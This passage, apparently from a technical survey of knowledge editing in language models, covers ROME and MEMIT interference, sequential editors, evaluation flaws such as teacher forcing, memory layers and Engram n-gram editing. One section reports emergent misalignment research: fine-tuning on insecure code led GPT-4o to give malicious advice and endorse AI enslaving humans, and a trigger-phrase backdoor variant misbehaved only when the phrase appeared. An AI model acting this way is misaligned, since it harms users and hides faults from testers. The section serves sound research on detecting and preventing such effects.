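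Doing the wide training in advance may avoid this problem. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) fine-tuned a model on synthetic documents about many different facts, with each document preceded by its fact in a special tag. The aim was to make the model treat any new fact in that tag as if it had learned it in pretraining. This came close to separate training for each fact on some tests and fell short on others, but results kept improving with more training facts. A developer would then have one large training run to assess, and each later update would be a line of text that an auditor could read and delete.

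For methods that learn from examples, the log should include the consequences the editor chose to demonstrate and the answers she chose to protect. A universe context is a convenient record of these choices because it is short enough to read. The 40,000 documents generated from it are too long to read in full, and any of them may add a claim that nobody approved.

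## Does a small update have only small effects?

In their main comparison, Meng and colleagues tested each ROME edit separately. A deployed model has to keep its earlier edits while it receives new ones, so a side effect too small to notice in one edit may matter after thousands of similar edits. A single update can also have large effects on topics far from its subject, even if it changes very few weights.

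### Why successive edits interfere

A ROME edit adds the product Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ to a weight matrix. Suppose an editor has moved one firm to Oslo by changing the output for its key, k₁, and now edits a second firm with the key k₂. The second edit changes the first firm's output by

Λ₂ × (C⁻¹k₂)ᵀk₁

The first edit stays intact only if (C⁻¹k₂)ᵀk₁ is zero. This number is usually small for unrelated subjects, but the shifts from many edits add up. If each later edit shifts the first firm's output by 1% of its size in a random direction, the shifts partly cancel, and their total grows with the square root of the number of edits. After 10,000 edits, the total is about as large as the output itself. If all the shifts pointed the same way, the total would reach that size after 100 edits.

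Repeated edits also change the matrix as a whole. Xu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked two measures of this in *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models*. The norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, measures the matrix's overall size. A layer's output is added to those of the other layers in the hidden state, so a layer whose norm keeps growing can outweigh the rest. The condition number compares how much the matrix stretches its inputs in the directions it stretches most and least. When it is high, the layer magnifies small differences between inputs far more in some directions than in others.

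In a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights, ROME and MEMIT sharply raised both measures over a series of CounterFact edits. AlphaEdit slowed the increase, but the matrix still deteriorated noticeably after many edits.

### Early collapses

In 2024, Akshat Gupta and colleagues reported that models edited repeatedly with ROME or MEMIT first forgot facts gradually and then abruptly lost most of their abilities. Sometimes a single ROME edit ruined a model.

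Researchers traced many of these sudden failures to ROME's code, which used two versions of the key, one averaged over several random texts and the other taken from the bare prompt. ROME's formula divides by (C⁻¹k)ᵀk, which could come close to zero when the two versions differed, making the update extremely large.

A corrected version, R-ROME, uses the key consistently, but it doesn't prevent the gradual damage. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (Jung, Son and Lim, 2026) used R-ROME to insert facts from a corrected version of MQuAKE, one after another, into a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights. After the last insertion, the model gave the new answer for only 7.4% of the facts.

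### Methods for thousands of edits

Several methods published in 2026 claim to remain stable over much longer series. Xu and colleagues multiply the weight matrix by an orthogonal matrix R instead of adding an update to it. An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths, so RᵀR is the identity matrix, and the norm stays the same:

‖RW‖² = tr(WᵀRᵀRW) = tr(WᵀW) = ‖W‖²

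Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The condition number doesn't change either. The editor chooses the R that best fits both the new outputs and a sample of old ones. Xu and colleagues report that this method improved editing performance by 12.08% over existing methods and preserved 95.73% of the models' general abilities.

However, a stable norm and condition number are weak evidence that an update has only local effects on behaviour. Xu and colleagues showed that both measures stayed constant when they multiplied a layer by a series of random orthogonal matrices, but a randomly rotated layer would give useless outputs.

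Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation*, instead keep every earlier edit in the calculation. Their method, RLSEdit, chooses the matrix W that minimises

Σ ‖WKᵢ − Vᵢ‖² + λ²‖W − W₀‖² + μ²‖WK₀ − V₀‖²

Kᵢ and Vᵢ are the keys and values of the i-th batch of edits, W₀ is the original matrix, and K₀ and V₀ are a sample of old keys and outputs. The first term penalises errors on all the edits so far, the second penalises drift from the original weights, and the third penalises changes to the sampled outputs. The editor can update the solution after each batch without reprocessing the earlier ones.

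After RLSEdit was used to make 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 in 100 batches, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 89.94% of cases, compared with 66.78% for AlphaEdit, 49.73% for MEMIT and 47.57% for ROME. Since the test compares only two answers, MEMIT and ROME scored about the same as random guessing. On a Qwen model, RLSEdit scored only slightly higher than AlphaEdit, at 94.45% against 94.10%.

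RLSEdit's early edits also faded. After all 10,000 edits, Llama 3 passed the same test on 81.28% of the first 4,000 but only 71.22% of the first 500. Wang, Lyu and colleagues prove a limit on how far the sampled outputs can drift, but each batch adds its initial error to that limit, so it becomes looser as edits accumulate. The limit also doesn't cover outputs outside the sample.

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *More Edits, More Stable*, studied a step that several recent editors share, which they call lifelong normalisation. For each new fact, these editors take a list of numbers z, made up of the layer's input and the gradient at its output. They rescale it as

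(z − m) / σ

where m and σ are the running average and standard deviation over all the edits so far. With this step, two editors made 20,000 edits to Llama 3 in 200 batches. Without it, their performance collapsed.

Surprisingly, the second half of the edits worked better when the first half had come before it. Ma and colleagues explain that a longer history gives more accurate values of m and σ, which makes each update better calibrated. They prove that successive updates then become nearly perpendicular and stay limited in size. The proof assumes that all edits come from one fixed distribution, which may not be true of real news. It also assumes that the gradient statistics change less and less over time, and the running estimates did settle down in their experiments, which is consistent with this assumption.

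An auditor needs a record of m and σ to check such an edit, because the same fact produces different updates depending on earlier edits.

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *HiEdit*, trained a hypernetwork to choose which layers to change in each edit. They made 8,000 edits to Llama 3, one at a time, using question-and-answer pairs from the ZsRE dataset. The edited model scored 82.10% on the new facts and 48.42% on unrelated questions. With another trained editor that used randomly chosen layers, the model scored almost the same on the new facts (81.00%) but only 30.32% on unrelated questions. So the choice of layers made little difference to whether an edit succeeded, as Hase and colleagues' results suggest, but it did affect how much the edits damaged answers to unrelated questions.

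Even HiEdit's score on unrelated questions isn't evidence of behavioural locality. The unedited model scored 38.64% on those questions, so the edits must have changed many of its answers, though they may have improved accuracy overall.

### What the long tests have in common and where they differ

A claim of stability over 10,000 edits depends heavily on how many edits the researchers applied at once. The main test of RLSEdit made 10,000 edits through 100 changes to the weights, each balancing 100 facts. HiEdit was tested on 8,000 edits made one at a time. Both studies also tested AlphaEdit on Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, and it scored 70.04% on ZsRE in the RLSEdit study but 16.22% in the HiEdit study. The studies may differ in other ways, but Wang, Sun and colleagues chose single edits for HiEdit because they expected them to be harder.

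Batches are also less useful for an audit, because the update alone doesn't show which of its 100 facts damaged an unrelated answer.

Results also depend on which facts are edited. Before any editing, Llama 3 scored 36.58% on ZsRE's new answers and 7.20% on CounterFact's. Many ZsRE edits therefore confirm or complete something the model has partly learned, while CounterFact edits contradict what it has learned.

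General tests, such as those of reading comprehension and grammar, can also miss damage to particular facts. After 20,000 ZsRE edits, HiEdit kept the model's average score on six language tasks close to its original level. But after 8,000 CounterFact edits, the model gave the true answer a higher probability than the false one on only 45.70% of questions about similar subjects, down from 89.77%.

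### Supplying part of the answer

Many studies score edits by teacher forcing, a procedure normally used in training. The tester appends the correct answer to the question, and the model predicts all the answer's tokens in a single pass, as *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) explains. A wrong prediction therefore has no effect on the next one.

Suppose the new answer is "University of Oslo", with each word counting as one token, but the edited model would answer "Leeds" on its own. Under teacher forcing, the model gets the first token wrong. The tester then supplies "University", and the model predicts "of". Given "University of", the model may predict "Oslo". If it does, it scores two out of three, even though it would not have produced the new answer on its own.

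Small errors also accumulate in longer answers. If a model has a 90% chance of getting each token right when all the previous ones are correct, it scores 90% on average under teacher forcing, but its chance of producing a correct five-token answer by itself is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

*The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) tested editing methods with and without teacher forcing, keeping everything else the same. Every method did worse when the model generated its own answers, and the weaker methods lost the most. The paper argues that testers should avoid teacher forcing, because nobody can supply the correct answer when the model is in use.

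Jung and colleagues report both kinds of score for the MQuAKE edits. GLIME is their own method, GRACE keeps edits in an external table, and WISE stores them in a separate set of weights. The figures are percentages.

| Method | New answers, teacher forcing | New answers, free generation | Unrelated answers, teacher forcing | Unrelated answers, free generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 4.4 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
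| GRACE | 31.0 | 3.5 | 57.1 | 71.4 |
| WISE | 47.9 | 19.3 | 32.8 | 12.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 91.2 | 60.4 | 32.4 | 20.9 |
| GLIME | 93.7 | 83.0 | 51.7 | 37.9 |

AlphaEdit scored almost perfectly on new answers under teacher forcing, but failed in about two-fifths of cases when the model answered freely. GRACE preserved unrelated answers best but inserted hardly any new ones. An editor that does nothing gets a perfect locality score, so an auditor should always read that score together with target success.

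GLIME combines each new edit with a few earlier ones and with pairs of better and worse replies to unrelated prompts. It also removes the part of each gradient that points along directions used by previous edits. These steps clearly improved the results, but the model still preserved well under half of the unrelated answers in free generation and answered only 18.4% of multi-hop questions correctly.

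### Comparing answers and matching strings

Teacher forcing is one of several scoring methods that can make an edit look better than it is. In *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025) scored the same edits in three ways. They checked whether each token of the expected answer was the model's top choice, whether the new answer was more probable than the old one, and whether the expected words appeared anywhere in the model's generated text.

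The choice of test can change how editors rank. On CounterFact, with GPT-J and batches of 16 edits, MEMIT ranked first of four editors (86.6%) when the test compared two answers, but last (31.2%) when it checked each token. Wang, Sun and colleagues found a similar gap for HiEdit. Its target success on CounterFact fell from 66.53% to 31.66% when they required the model's top choice to be correct.

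Searching generated text for the expected answer avoids giving the model that answer, but it produces false positives. In one example, a model had to complete "Alcide De Gasperi worked in" with "Rome". It wrote about his career in the Italian Parliament and then incorrectly added that he was born in Rome, which counted as a success. Pohl and colleagues manually checked 200 examples and found that false positives became more common as the generated text grew longer.

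The unedited GPT-J scored 54.3% on RippleEdits under string matching, more than any of the four editors, but it came last when the test checked each token.

A credible test should therefore check whether the answers the model generates itself are right. An audit log should also contain the questions and the full replies, because auditors can't tell much from a percentage without knowing how it was measured.

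### Why contradictions do more damage

All these tests mix updates that add a fact about something the model has never encountered with updates that replace a fact it already believes. In 2025, researchers compared the two kinds on GPT-2 and GPT-J and found that replacing a fact was much more dangerous.

The researchers first trained the small version of GPT-2 on 2,000 facts, and then on 1,000 new facts that didn't contradict them. Ordinary fine-tuning on the new facts left accuracy on the old facts at about 93%. When they changed only neurons that earlier training had hardly used, accuracy on the old facts stayed above 98%.

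Next, they trained the model on 1,000 statements that contradicted the new facts. The model then forgot a large share of the original 2,000 facts, even though none of the statements concerned them. This happened whether the researchers updated heavily used neurons, little-used neurons or a random selection. Even 10 to 100 contradictions caused serious forgetting, and the model lost up to 80% of its unrelated knowledge. GPT-2 XL and GPT-J showed the same pattern.

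The way training works suggests a partial explanation. Each update raises the score of the correct next token and lowers the score of every other token in proportion to the probability the model gives it. Suppose a model knows nothing about an invented person and considers 100 native languages equally likely. Training it to answer "Kurdish" raises the score for Kurdish and lowers each of the other 99 scores very slightly. If the model is instead 99% sure that the person speaks French, the update lowers the score for French far more than any other. Many other facts also have "French" as their answer, so lowering its score for one person may lower it for others.

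This doesn't explain why facts with quite different answers were lost too, and the researchers didn't establish a mechanism. The experiment's design may also have exaggerated the damage. The 2,000 old facts had themselves been added by recent fine-tuning, so they may have been more fragile than knowledge from pretraining, which the model has usually seen in many different texts.

It is unclear how far the result applies to larger models. The largest one tested, GPT-J, has 6 billion weights and dates from 2021. Zheng and colleagues' test with false facts suggests that the problem persists in a Llama model with 8 billion weights but can be avoided at that size. To avoid it, they also trained the model on examples of unchanged facts, rather than changing fewer neurons.

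An editor could also screen updates in advance. The researchers trained simple classifiers on a model's activations and gradients to tell whether a statement was familiar, new or contradictory. The best classifiers were about 95% accurate on facts from pretraining, but the facts were simple and the new facts were mostly about invented names.

They also suggest keeping the old fact and adding its context, much as people remember what used to be true. An editor would add that the firm was in Leeds until its move and has been in Oslo since, instead of replacing Leeds with Oslo. This avoids a contradiction and preserves the history for an auditor, but the model then has to choose the current answer whenever a question doesn't mention a date.

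### Narrow training with broad effects

Besides erasing facts, narrow training can change how a model behaves in general. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant inserted security flaws without telling the user. The model then gave malicious advice and claimed that AI should enslave humans, even in conversations unrelated to code. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original GPT-4o never did. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

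The flawed code wasn't enough by itself to cause the change. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, the fine-tuned model didn't become broadly misaligned. In another version, the training examples contained flawed code only when the prompt included a trigger phrase. That model behaved badly only when the prompt included the phrase, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would probably have found nothing wrong.

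Later in 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice. They found that a single rank-one LoRA adapter was enough. Like a ROME edit, such an adapter changes one matrix by the product of a column b and a row aᵀ. For an input x, the layer's output therefore changes by

b (a·x)

The low rank means that the output can change in only one direction, b, but it doesn't limit which inputs cause the change, because that depends on a·x. ROME uses the matrix C to keep a·x small for most other inputs. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such constraint, so a·x may be large for almost any input, and the adapter then pushes the model in the same direction whatever the subject. This is strong evidence against assuming that a localised change to the parameters has only localised effects on behaviour, though the adapter learned from thousands of examples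 and a ROME edit inserts only one fact.

Training on harmless facts can have broad effects too. Betley and other researchers later fine-tuned a model to use outdated names for birds. It sometimes answered questions unrelated to birds as if it were living in the nineteenth century, for instance by describing the telegraph as a recent invention. A log entry reading "bird names: modern → historical" would have described the training data correctly but omitted the most important change.

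One explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of writer, and fine-tuning changes which kind it imitates. A careless or malicious writer would write insecure code and also give bad advice on other subjects. Researchers at OpenAI found support for this using a sparse autoencoder. One feature that responded to text by morally questionable characters became more active in misaligned models, and the researchers could increase the misalignment by strengthening that feature or reduce it by suppressing the feature.

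Soligo, Turner and colleagues offered a complementary explanation: general misbehaviour is easier to learn than misbehaviour on one subject. To train a model that gave bad advice only about medicine, they had to penalise changes in its answers on other subjects. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the model became broadly misaligned. General misbehaviour also fitted the training data better for a given amount of change to the weights. If this explanation is right, keeping an update as small as possible could make its effects broader.

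The penalty can limit the effects if the editor can list enough of the inputs she wants to protect. The OpenAI researchers also found that further fine-tuning on just a few hundred good examples largely restored normal behaviour. But someone has to notice the problem first, and Betley's trigger experiment shows how easily a test can miss it.

In another method, inoculation prompting, the training examples include an instruction that explicitly asks for the bad behaviour. The model can then fit the examples by following the instruction, so its behaviour without the instruction changes less. The bad behaviour may still return if a later prompt resembles the one used in training.

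## Can a network be built so that each fact has its own place?

The methods described so far edit networks that weren't designed for editing, in which facts share weights. An alternative is to design a network that stores each fact in its own place.

### What the network must provide

Take the firm whose headquarters moved from Leeds to Oslo, and call it Hale Textiles. To change this fact as easily as a row in a table, an editor needs a network with five properties:

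- Each item has an address, so the editor can work out which weights hold the firm's headquarters.
- Each address has few readers. Only inputs about the headquarters use those weights.
- A write touches nothing else. Every other weight stays as it was.
- There is no hidden second copy, meaning that no other part of the network also stores Leeds and supplies it when someone words the question differently.
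- The rest of the network still reads the entry correctly after the change. It can answer "Oslo", and it can also work out that the firm now keeps its accounts in kroner.

An ordinary transformer has only one of these properties, which is that an editor can confine an update to weights she specified in advance. Its neurons serve many features at once because of superposition, and several layers may hold the same fact.

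Two of the properties are hard to combine. Having few queries read an address protects other facts, but every wording of the question still has to reach it. "Which city is Hale Textiles run from?" must read the same entry as "Where is the headquarters of Hale Textiles?", while "Who is the founder of Hale Textiles?" must not, although its wording is closer to the headquarters question. All the designs below have trouble with this.

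### Memory layers

A memory layer takes the place of a feed-forward layer in a transformer. It contains a large table of slots, and each slot i has a trainable key kᵢ and a trainable value vᵢ. For a hidden state x, the layer works as follows:

1. It turns x into a query q by multiplying it by a learned matrix.
2. It compares q with the keys and selects the k slots with the highest products q·kᵢ.
3. It converts these products into shares that add up to 1: sᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ) / Σ exp(q·kⱼ), where the sum covers the selected slots only.
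4. It outputs the weighted sum of the selected values, Σ sᵢvᵢ, after a further scaling that depends on x.

Suppose a table has four slots, the products are 3, 2, −1 and −4, and k is 2. The layer selects the first two slots and gives them shares of 0.73 and 0.27. The other two contribute nothing, so an editor could rewrite their values without affecting this output.

Geva and colleagues found that a typical input activates a large share of the keys in an ordinary feed-forward layer. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) instead used a table with a million slots, of which each token reads at most 128.

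This gives an auditor a guarantee that no edit to an ordinary layer can give. An editor can change only the values in some slots and freeze everything else, including the keys. If the model read none of those slots when processing a text before the edit, it will process that text exactly as it did before. The auditor can therefore run the old model on any collection of texts, record which slots it reads for each one, and list the texts that the edit can't affect. She has to run the model because the queries are learned and nobody can predict them from the words.

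### Choosing which slots to train

Memory layers don't prevent forgetting by themselves. When Lin and colleagues trained every slot that a batch of new text had read, the model still forgot, probably because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar. They therefore trained only the slots that were unusually active on the new text. To find them, they borrowed a formula called TF-IDF, which search engines use to pick out the words that distinguish one document from others:

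score(i) = c(i) / Σ c(j) × ln( (B + 1) / (b(i) + 1) )

Here c(i) is the number of times the new batch reads slot i, and the sum covers all slots. B is the number of background batches, which contain general pretraining text, and b(i) is the number of those batches that read slot i at least once. Lin and colleagues used 1,000 background batches. For a new batch with 10,000 reads in total, two slots might compare like this:

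| Slot | Reads in the new batch | Background batches that read it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 999 | 0.03 × ln(1001/1000) ≈ 0.00003 |
| B | 40 | 9 | 0.004 × ln(1001/10) ≈ 0.018 |

The network reads slot A more often than slot B when it processes the new text, but the same is true for almost every other text. Slot B scores about 600 times higher, so the method trains B, not A.

Lin and colleagues tested this on a model with 1.3 billion weights, in which a memory layer replaced the feed-forward layer in the middle of the network. They taught it 1,000 trivia facts one after another, filling each batch with rewordings of a single fact and training the 500 highest-scoring slots. The model's score on NaturalQuestions, a set of general questions it hadn't trained on, fell by 11%. It fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model and by 71% after LoRA, although neither method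 taught the model more of the new facts. When the training material was 1,824 Wikipedia passages, updating the slots again taught the model as much as the other methods did and caused much less forgetting.

Part of the gap may come from the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The sparse method used plain gradient descent, while the other two used AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight. Lin and colleagues report that the sparse method still forgot less when all three used AdamW, and that the other two didn't benefit similarly from plain gradient descent.

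Reducing forgetting doesn't make the changes readable, however. Storing one fact may change 500 slots of 1,024 numbers each, or 512,000 numbers in total. An auditor can list the changed slots, but she can't tell from the list that the change concerned a headquarters. She also can't assume that those slots store only that fact. The background counts stay fixed during training, so a slot that stores an earlier fact still counts as rarely used, and a later fact may overwrite it. To prevent this, a developer would have to add the earlier facts to the background text.

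A partial replication in 2026 had mixed results. Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, wanted to add memory layers to an existing model instead of training a new one. They removed three feed-forward layers from a Qwen model with half a billion weights, put untrained memory layers in their place, and trained these on general instructions until the model worked again. They also tried another score for choosing slots:

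score(i) = p(i) × ln( p(i) / r(i) )

where p(i) is slot i's share of the reads in the new batch and r(i) is its share in the background. This favours slots that the new text uses more than the background would suggest. TF-IDF preserved general knowledge better when the model learned trivia facts, and the new score did better when it learned from another set of questions, so neither rule is clearly the right one.

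Both versions learned quickly with little forgetting, which supports the original finding. But full fine-tuning barely learned the new facts in this experiment, which suggests it was a weak comparison. Goyal and colleagues didn't test LoRA, gave their results only as graphs, and described their training data inconsistently.

### Addresses made from words

In a memory layer, the address depends on a learned query. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes Engram, a design from DeepSeek and Peking University that computes the address directly from the text. At each position, Engram takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens as n-grams (sequences of n tokens). A hash function, a fixed formula that scrambles its input, turns each n-gram into a row number in a table, and Engram reads the vector stored in that row.

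A vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens allows ten billion different pairs, far too many for each to have its own row. Some n-grams therefore share a row, which is called a collision. To reduce the effect of collisions, Engram uses eight tables for each length of n-gram, each with its own hash function. In a simplified version with two small tables, the row for a pair of tokens numbered a and b is the remainder when 3a + 5b is divided by 7 in the first table, and the remainder when 2a + b is divided by 11 in the second.

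| Phrase | Token numbers | Row in table 1 | Row in table 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hale Textiles | 12, 30 | 4 | 10 |
| open harbour | 5, 9 | 4 | 8 |

The two phrases share row 4 of the first table but use different rows in the second, so the model can still distinguish them. However, changing that shared row would alter what the model retrieves for both phrases.

Engram joins the vectors from all the tables into one vector e and decides how much of it to use by means of a gate:

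α = σ( norm(h) · norm(W_K e) / √d )

h is the current hidden state, which carries information about the earlier text, W_K is a learned matrix, and d is the length of the hidden state. The function norm rescales a vector to a standard size, and σ squeezes the result into the range between 0 and 1. Engram then adds α W_V e to the hidden state, where W_V is another learned matrix, after a small further step that mixes in neighbouring positions. If the stored vector doesn't fit the context, α is close to 0 and the entry has almost no effect.

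Engram's gate opened at the end of names such as "Alexander the Great" and stock phrases such as "By the way". Engram therefore gives addresses to phrases, which may or may not correspond to facts.

Cheng and colleagues built Engram to make models more capable, not editable. They put part of a model's 26.7 billion weights in Engram tables and compared it with a model that had no tables but was the same size and took the same compute to run. The model with Engram scored 60.4 on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, while the other scored 57.4. Newer models from DeepSeek and Qwen also use n-gram memories, so an editing method for this design could be useful in practice.

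An auditor can find which inputs use an entry without running the model, which she can't do with a memory layer. She only needs to search for the phrases that lead to the changed rows.

### EngramEdit

*EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) changed facts by editing only the n-gram memory. The model was LongCat-Flash-Lite, which has 68.5 billion weights, 31.4 billion of them in n-gram tables. It reads n-grams of two, three and four tokens and has no gate, so it averages the stored vectors with the token's ordinary representation.

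An edit has three steps.

1. The model writes four rewordings of the statement, mainly varying the words just before the subject's name.
2. As in ROME, gradient descent searches for a vector δ that produces the new answer, here in all five wordings, when added to the memory's output at the end of the name.
3. The editor lists the n-grams that end there and calculates a change uⱼ for each, so that every wording receives about δ in total.

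The last step minimises

Σ ‖ (sum of the uⱼ that wording p reads) − δ ‖² + Σ λⱼ‖uⱼ‖²

where the first sum covers the wordings p and the second covers the n-grams j. The penalty λⱼ is larger for short and common n-grams, because more unrelated texts read them.

For example, suppose δ is 1, each word is a token, and the only n-grams are two or three words long. The editor has two wordings, "The headquarters of Hale Textiles is in" and "Where does Hale Textiles have its headquarters?". The network reads "Hale Textiles" in both, "of Hale Textiles" in the first, and "does Hale Textiles" in the second. With a penalty of 0.4 on the short phrase and 0.1 on each longer one, the best changes are 0.3125 for the short phrase and 0.625 for each longer one.

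| Text | Changed phrases that it reads | Share of δ that it receives |
|---|---|---|
| The headquarters of Hale Textiles is in | "Hale Textiles", "of Hale Textiles" | 94% |
| Where does Hale Textiles have its headquarters? | "Hale Textiles", "does Hale Textiles" | 94% |
| Which city is Hale Textiles run from? | "Hale Textiles" | 31% |
| The founder of Hale Textiles is | "Hale Textiles", "of Hale Textiles" | 94% |

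Because the address is tied to a particular wording of the firm's name rather than to the fact, a new wording of the same question receives less than a third of the change, while a sentence about the founder receives nearly all of it. The rest of the network then has to use the change for text about the headquarters and ignore it for text about the founder. Using the four-word phrase "headquarters of Hale Textiles" as the address would separate the two, but a longer firm name could take up all four words.

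Cai and colleagues made 2,000 edits in batches of 100, using CounterFact's false statements and ZsRE's question-and-answer pairs. They compared EngramEdit with several methods, including direct fine-tuning of the n-gram memory and MoEEdit, which adapts AlphaEdit's approach to this kind of model. The figures are percentages.

| Method | CounterFact: new answers | Rewordings | Similar subjects | ZsRE: new answers | Rewordings | Unrelated questions |
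|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 9.5 | 11.2 | 86.8 | 36.9 | 36.5 | 41.6 |
| Fine-tuning of one layer | 94.9 | 63.6 | 43.8 | 76.7 | 76.8 | 43.1 |
| MoEEdit | 99.1 | 67.1 | 63.5 | 85.1 | 78.7 | 44.4 |
| Fine-tuning of the memory | 99.0 | 59.1 | 85.2 | 66.9 | 56.5 | 36.9 |
| EngramEdit | 99.5 | 97.0 | 85.2 | 97.3 | 93.7 | 38.3 |

On CounterFact, both methods that edited the memory left answers about similar subjects almost unchanged, while those that edited the network's other weights did much more damage. This is good evidence that where an edit is made can matter. However, CounterFact's locality test covers only other subjects, so it wouldn't show whether changing a company's headquarters had damaged the model's answer about the same company's founder.

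The scores for new answers have the weaknesses described earlier, since CounterFact's test compares only two answers and ZsRE's uses teacher forcing. EngramEdit scored much lower on MQuAKE, where the model had to generate its own answers. With step-by-step reasoning, the edited model answered 36.9% of two-hop questions and 15.1% of four-hop questions correctly, compared with 12.6% and 9.7% for the best alternative.

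The ZsRE results for locality are also less favourable. In a separate run of 2,000 edits, EngramEdit turned 5.25% of the answers to unrelated questions from right to wrong. The model had answered only about 42% of them correctly before the edits, so it lost roughly one correct answer in eight. MoEEdit turned only 2.30% from right to wrong, even though it edited weights that every input may use. Editing an addressed memory can therefore damage more unrelated answers than a constrained edit to shared weights, at least on some questions.

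Cai and colleagues also tested whether the new answers came from the entries that the editor had changed. After 2,000 CounterFact edits, they switched off the changes for one fact at a time, fewer than five entries on average. Of 5,850 successful answers, 5,228 reverted. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen changes reverted none. For most facts, then, the editor can identify a handful of entries on which the new answer depends, which no method that spreads an update over a dense matrix can do.

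### Facts about one user

In *User as Engram*, Li (2026), of the company Pine AI, used the same kind of memory to add facts about individual users, such as the name of a person's doctor. DeepSeek had not released a trained Engram model, so Li trained four small ones with 178 million to 1.22 billion weights.

To store a fact, the system hashes the last two and three tokens of the words that should trigger it, such as "my doctor is", to find about 16 rows. It then sets these rows so that the model continues with the right name. Each user has a private list of changed rows, which the server inserts before answering that user's request and removes afterwards. A hundred facts take up about 88 kilobytes.

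In tests with 16 facts, writing a fact raised the gate value at the trigger from 0.02 to 0.99 and left the hidden states at all other positions exactly the same. A LoRA adapter trained on a single fact changed the hidden states at every position in every layer. On unrelated text, LoRA adapters trained on users' facts increased the model's error by 1.78 bits per byte, while the Engram rows increased it by 0.00005.

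The size of this contrast depends on the set-up. The adapters received 1,500 training steps per fact, and the model was small and had not been trained to follow instructions. When Li trained adapters on stronger models that had such training, the models' answers to indirect questions usually improved. The exact locality also has a limit. Because attention passes information forward, a trigger in the middle of a text can affect everything after it.

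A single user's rows can still interfere with each other. With 1,000 facts inserted together, the model's first choice was correct for only 35% of them. Li traced this to rows that are active in the same text, because recall stayed at 98% or more when each fact had private rows.

The position of the memory in the network mattered too. Li's method writes to a late layer, where the model's prediction of the next token is nearly final. When Li wrote the same facts into an early layer instead, recall fell from 100% to about a quarter, because the later layers transformed the new vector before it could affect the answer. EngramEdit writes at the very start of the network and still succeeds, but it searches for a vector that will have the intended effect after passing through all the later layers. With either method, storing a fact at the correct address does not ensure that the rest of the network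 will use it as intended.

### Rewordings, collisions and second copies

An n-gram memory matches words, so a rewording can miss the entry. After 2,000 CounterFact edits, the model read at least one entry changed for the relevant fact on about 98% of unseen rewordings. The other 2% accounted for half of all failures on rewordings. EngramEdit scored 97.0% on rewordings with the four generated wordings and 75.0% without them. Li found the same weakness and wrote the fact at every anticipated wording, which raised recall on reworded queries to 96.9%. Both methods require a person or the model to think of the wordings in advance.

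Shorter n-gram addresses match more wordings of a fact but also more unrelated text. When Cai and colleagues edited only two-token n-grams, the model gave the new answer for 96.4% of rewordings and kept 84.5% of its answers about similar subjects. With four-token n-grams alone, the figures were 57.8% and 87.4%. An editor can choose the length that best suits their needs, but no length matches every wording of a fact and nothing else.

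Hash collisions, like the one between "Hale Textiles" and "open harbour", are one of two kinds of collision, and they arise because the tables are too small. EngramEdit avoids them by leaving the original tables alone and keeping its changes in a separate list, indexed by the exact tokens. The model adds an entry from this list whenever that entry's n-gram appears. This works, but the list is almost a small database attached to the network.

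Two facts can also depend on the same phrase, which no hash function can prevent. After 5,000 edits, only 433 facts shared a changed n-gram with another fact, but they included 48 of the 49 facts whose edits failed. Cai and colleagues prove that if two edits read exactly the same n-grams but require different changes, no update can satisfy both. Li's system has a cruder version of this problem, because when two facts have the same trigger, the later one overwrites the earlier one.

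Shared phrases also explain most of the damage to other facts. After 2,000 CounterFact edits, 567 answers about similar subjects had changed from right to wrong. In about 80% of these cases, the model read entries that had been changed only to edit other facts. Testing each edit on its own related questions would miss most of this damage, because it appears in questions paired with other edits.

The frozen part of the network may hold second copies of facts stored in the tables. When Cheng and colleagues switched off the Engram tables in a trained model, its scores on factual tests fell to between 29% and 44% of their original level, while its reading comprehension scores stayed between 81% and 93%. The tables are clearly important for facts, but the comparison exaggerates their share because the model had never learned to work without them. The model still answered some factual questions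 with the tables off, so those facts, or parts of them, must be stored in the other weights.

An edit to the memory therefore adds a signal for Oslo but doesn't remove what the rest of the network has learned about Leeds. When Cai and colleagues switched off a fact's changes, the model went back to preferring the old answer. This makes the change easy to undo, but a question whose wording doesn't activate the new entries will probably get the outdated answer, with nothing to warn the user. Li's facts avoid this problem because they are new to the model, so it has no old answers to give.

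The memory also can't combine entries. Li stored pairs of facts such as "my doctor is Patel" and "Patel works at Globex" and asked where the user's doctor works. The model recalled each fact alone 99.2% of the time. It answered 90.6% of the combined questions correctly when the question ended in the words that trigger the second fact, but 12.9% otherwise. Step-by-step reasoning helped in EngramEdit's test on MQuAKE, probably because writing out an intermediate answer, such as "the doctor is Patel", puts the name into the text, where it can trigger the next entry.

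Li's remedy was to add a single LoRA adapter, shared by all users and trained on other people's facts, which taught the model how to reason from such facts. The rows still held the facts themselves. In one run with 20 users, the combination answered 44% of indirect questions, compared with 23% for the rows alone and 6% for a separate adapter per user. The shared adapter made the model worse on unrelated text, but an auditor would have to assess that harm only once, and the individual facts did not add to it.

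### Assigning subjects to parts of a network

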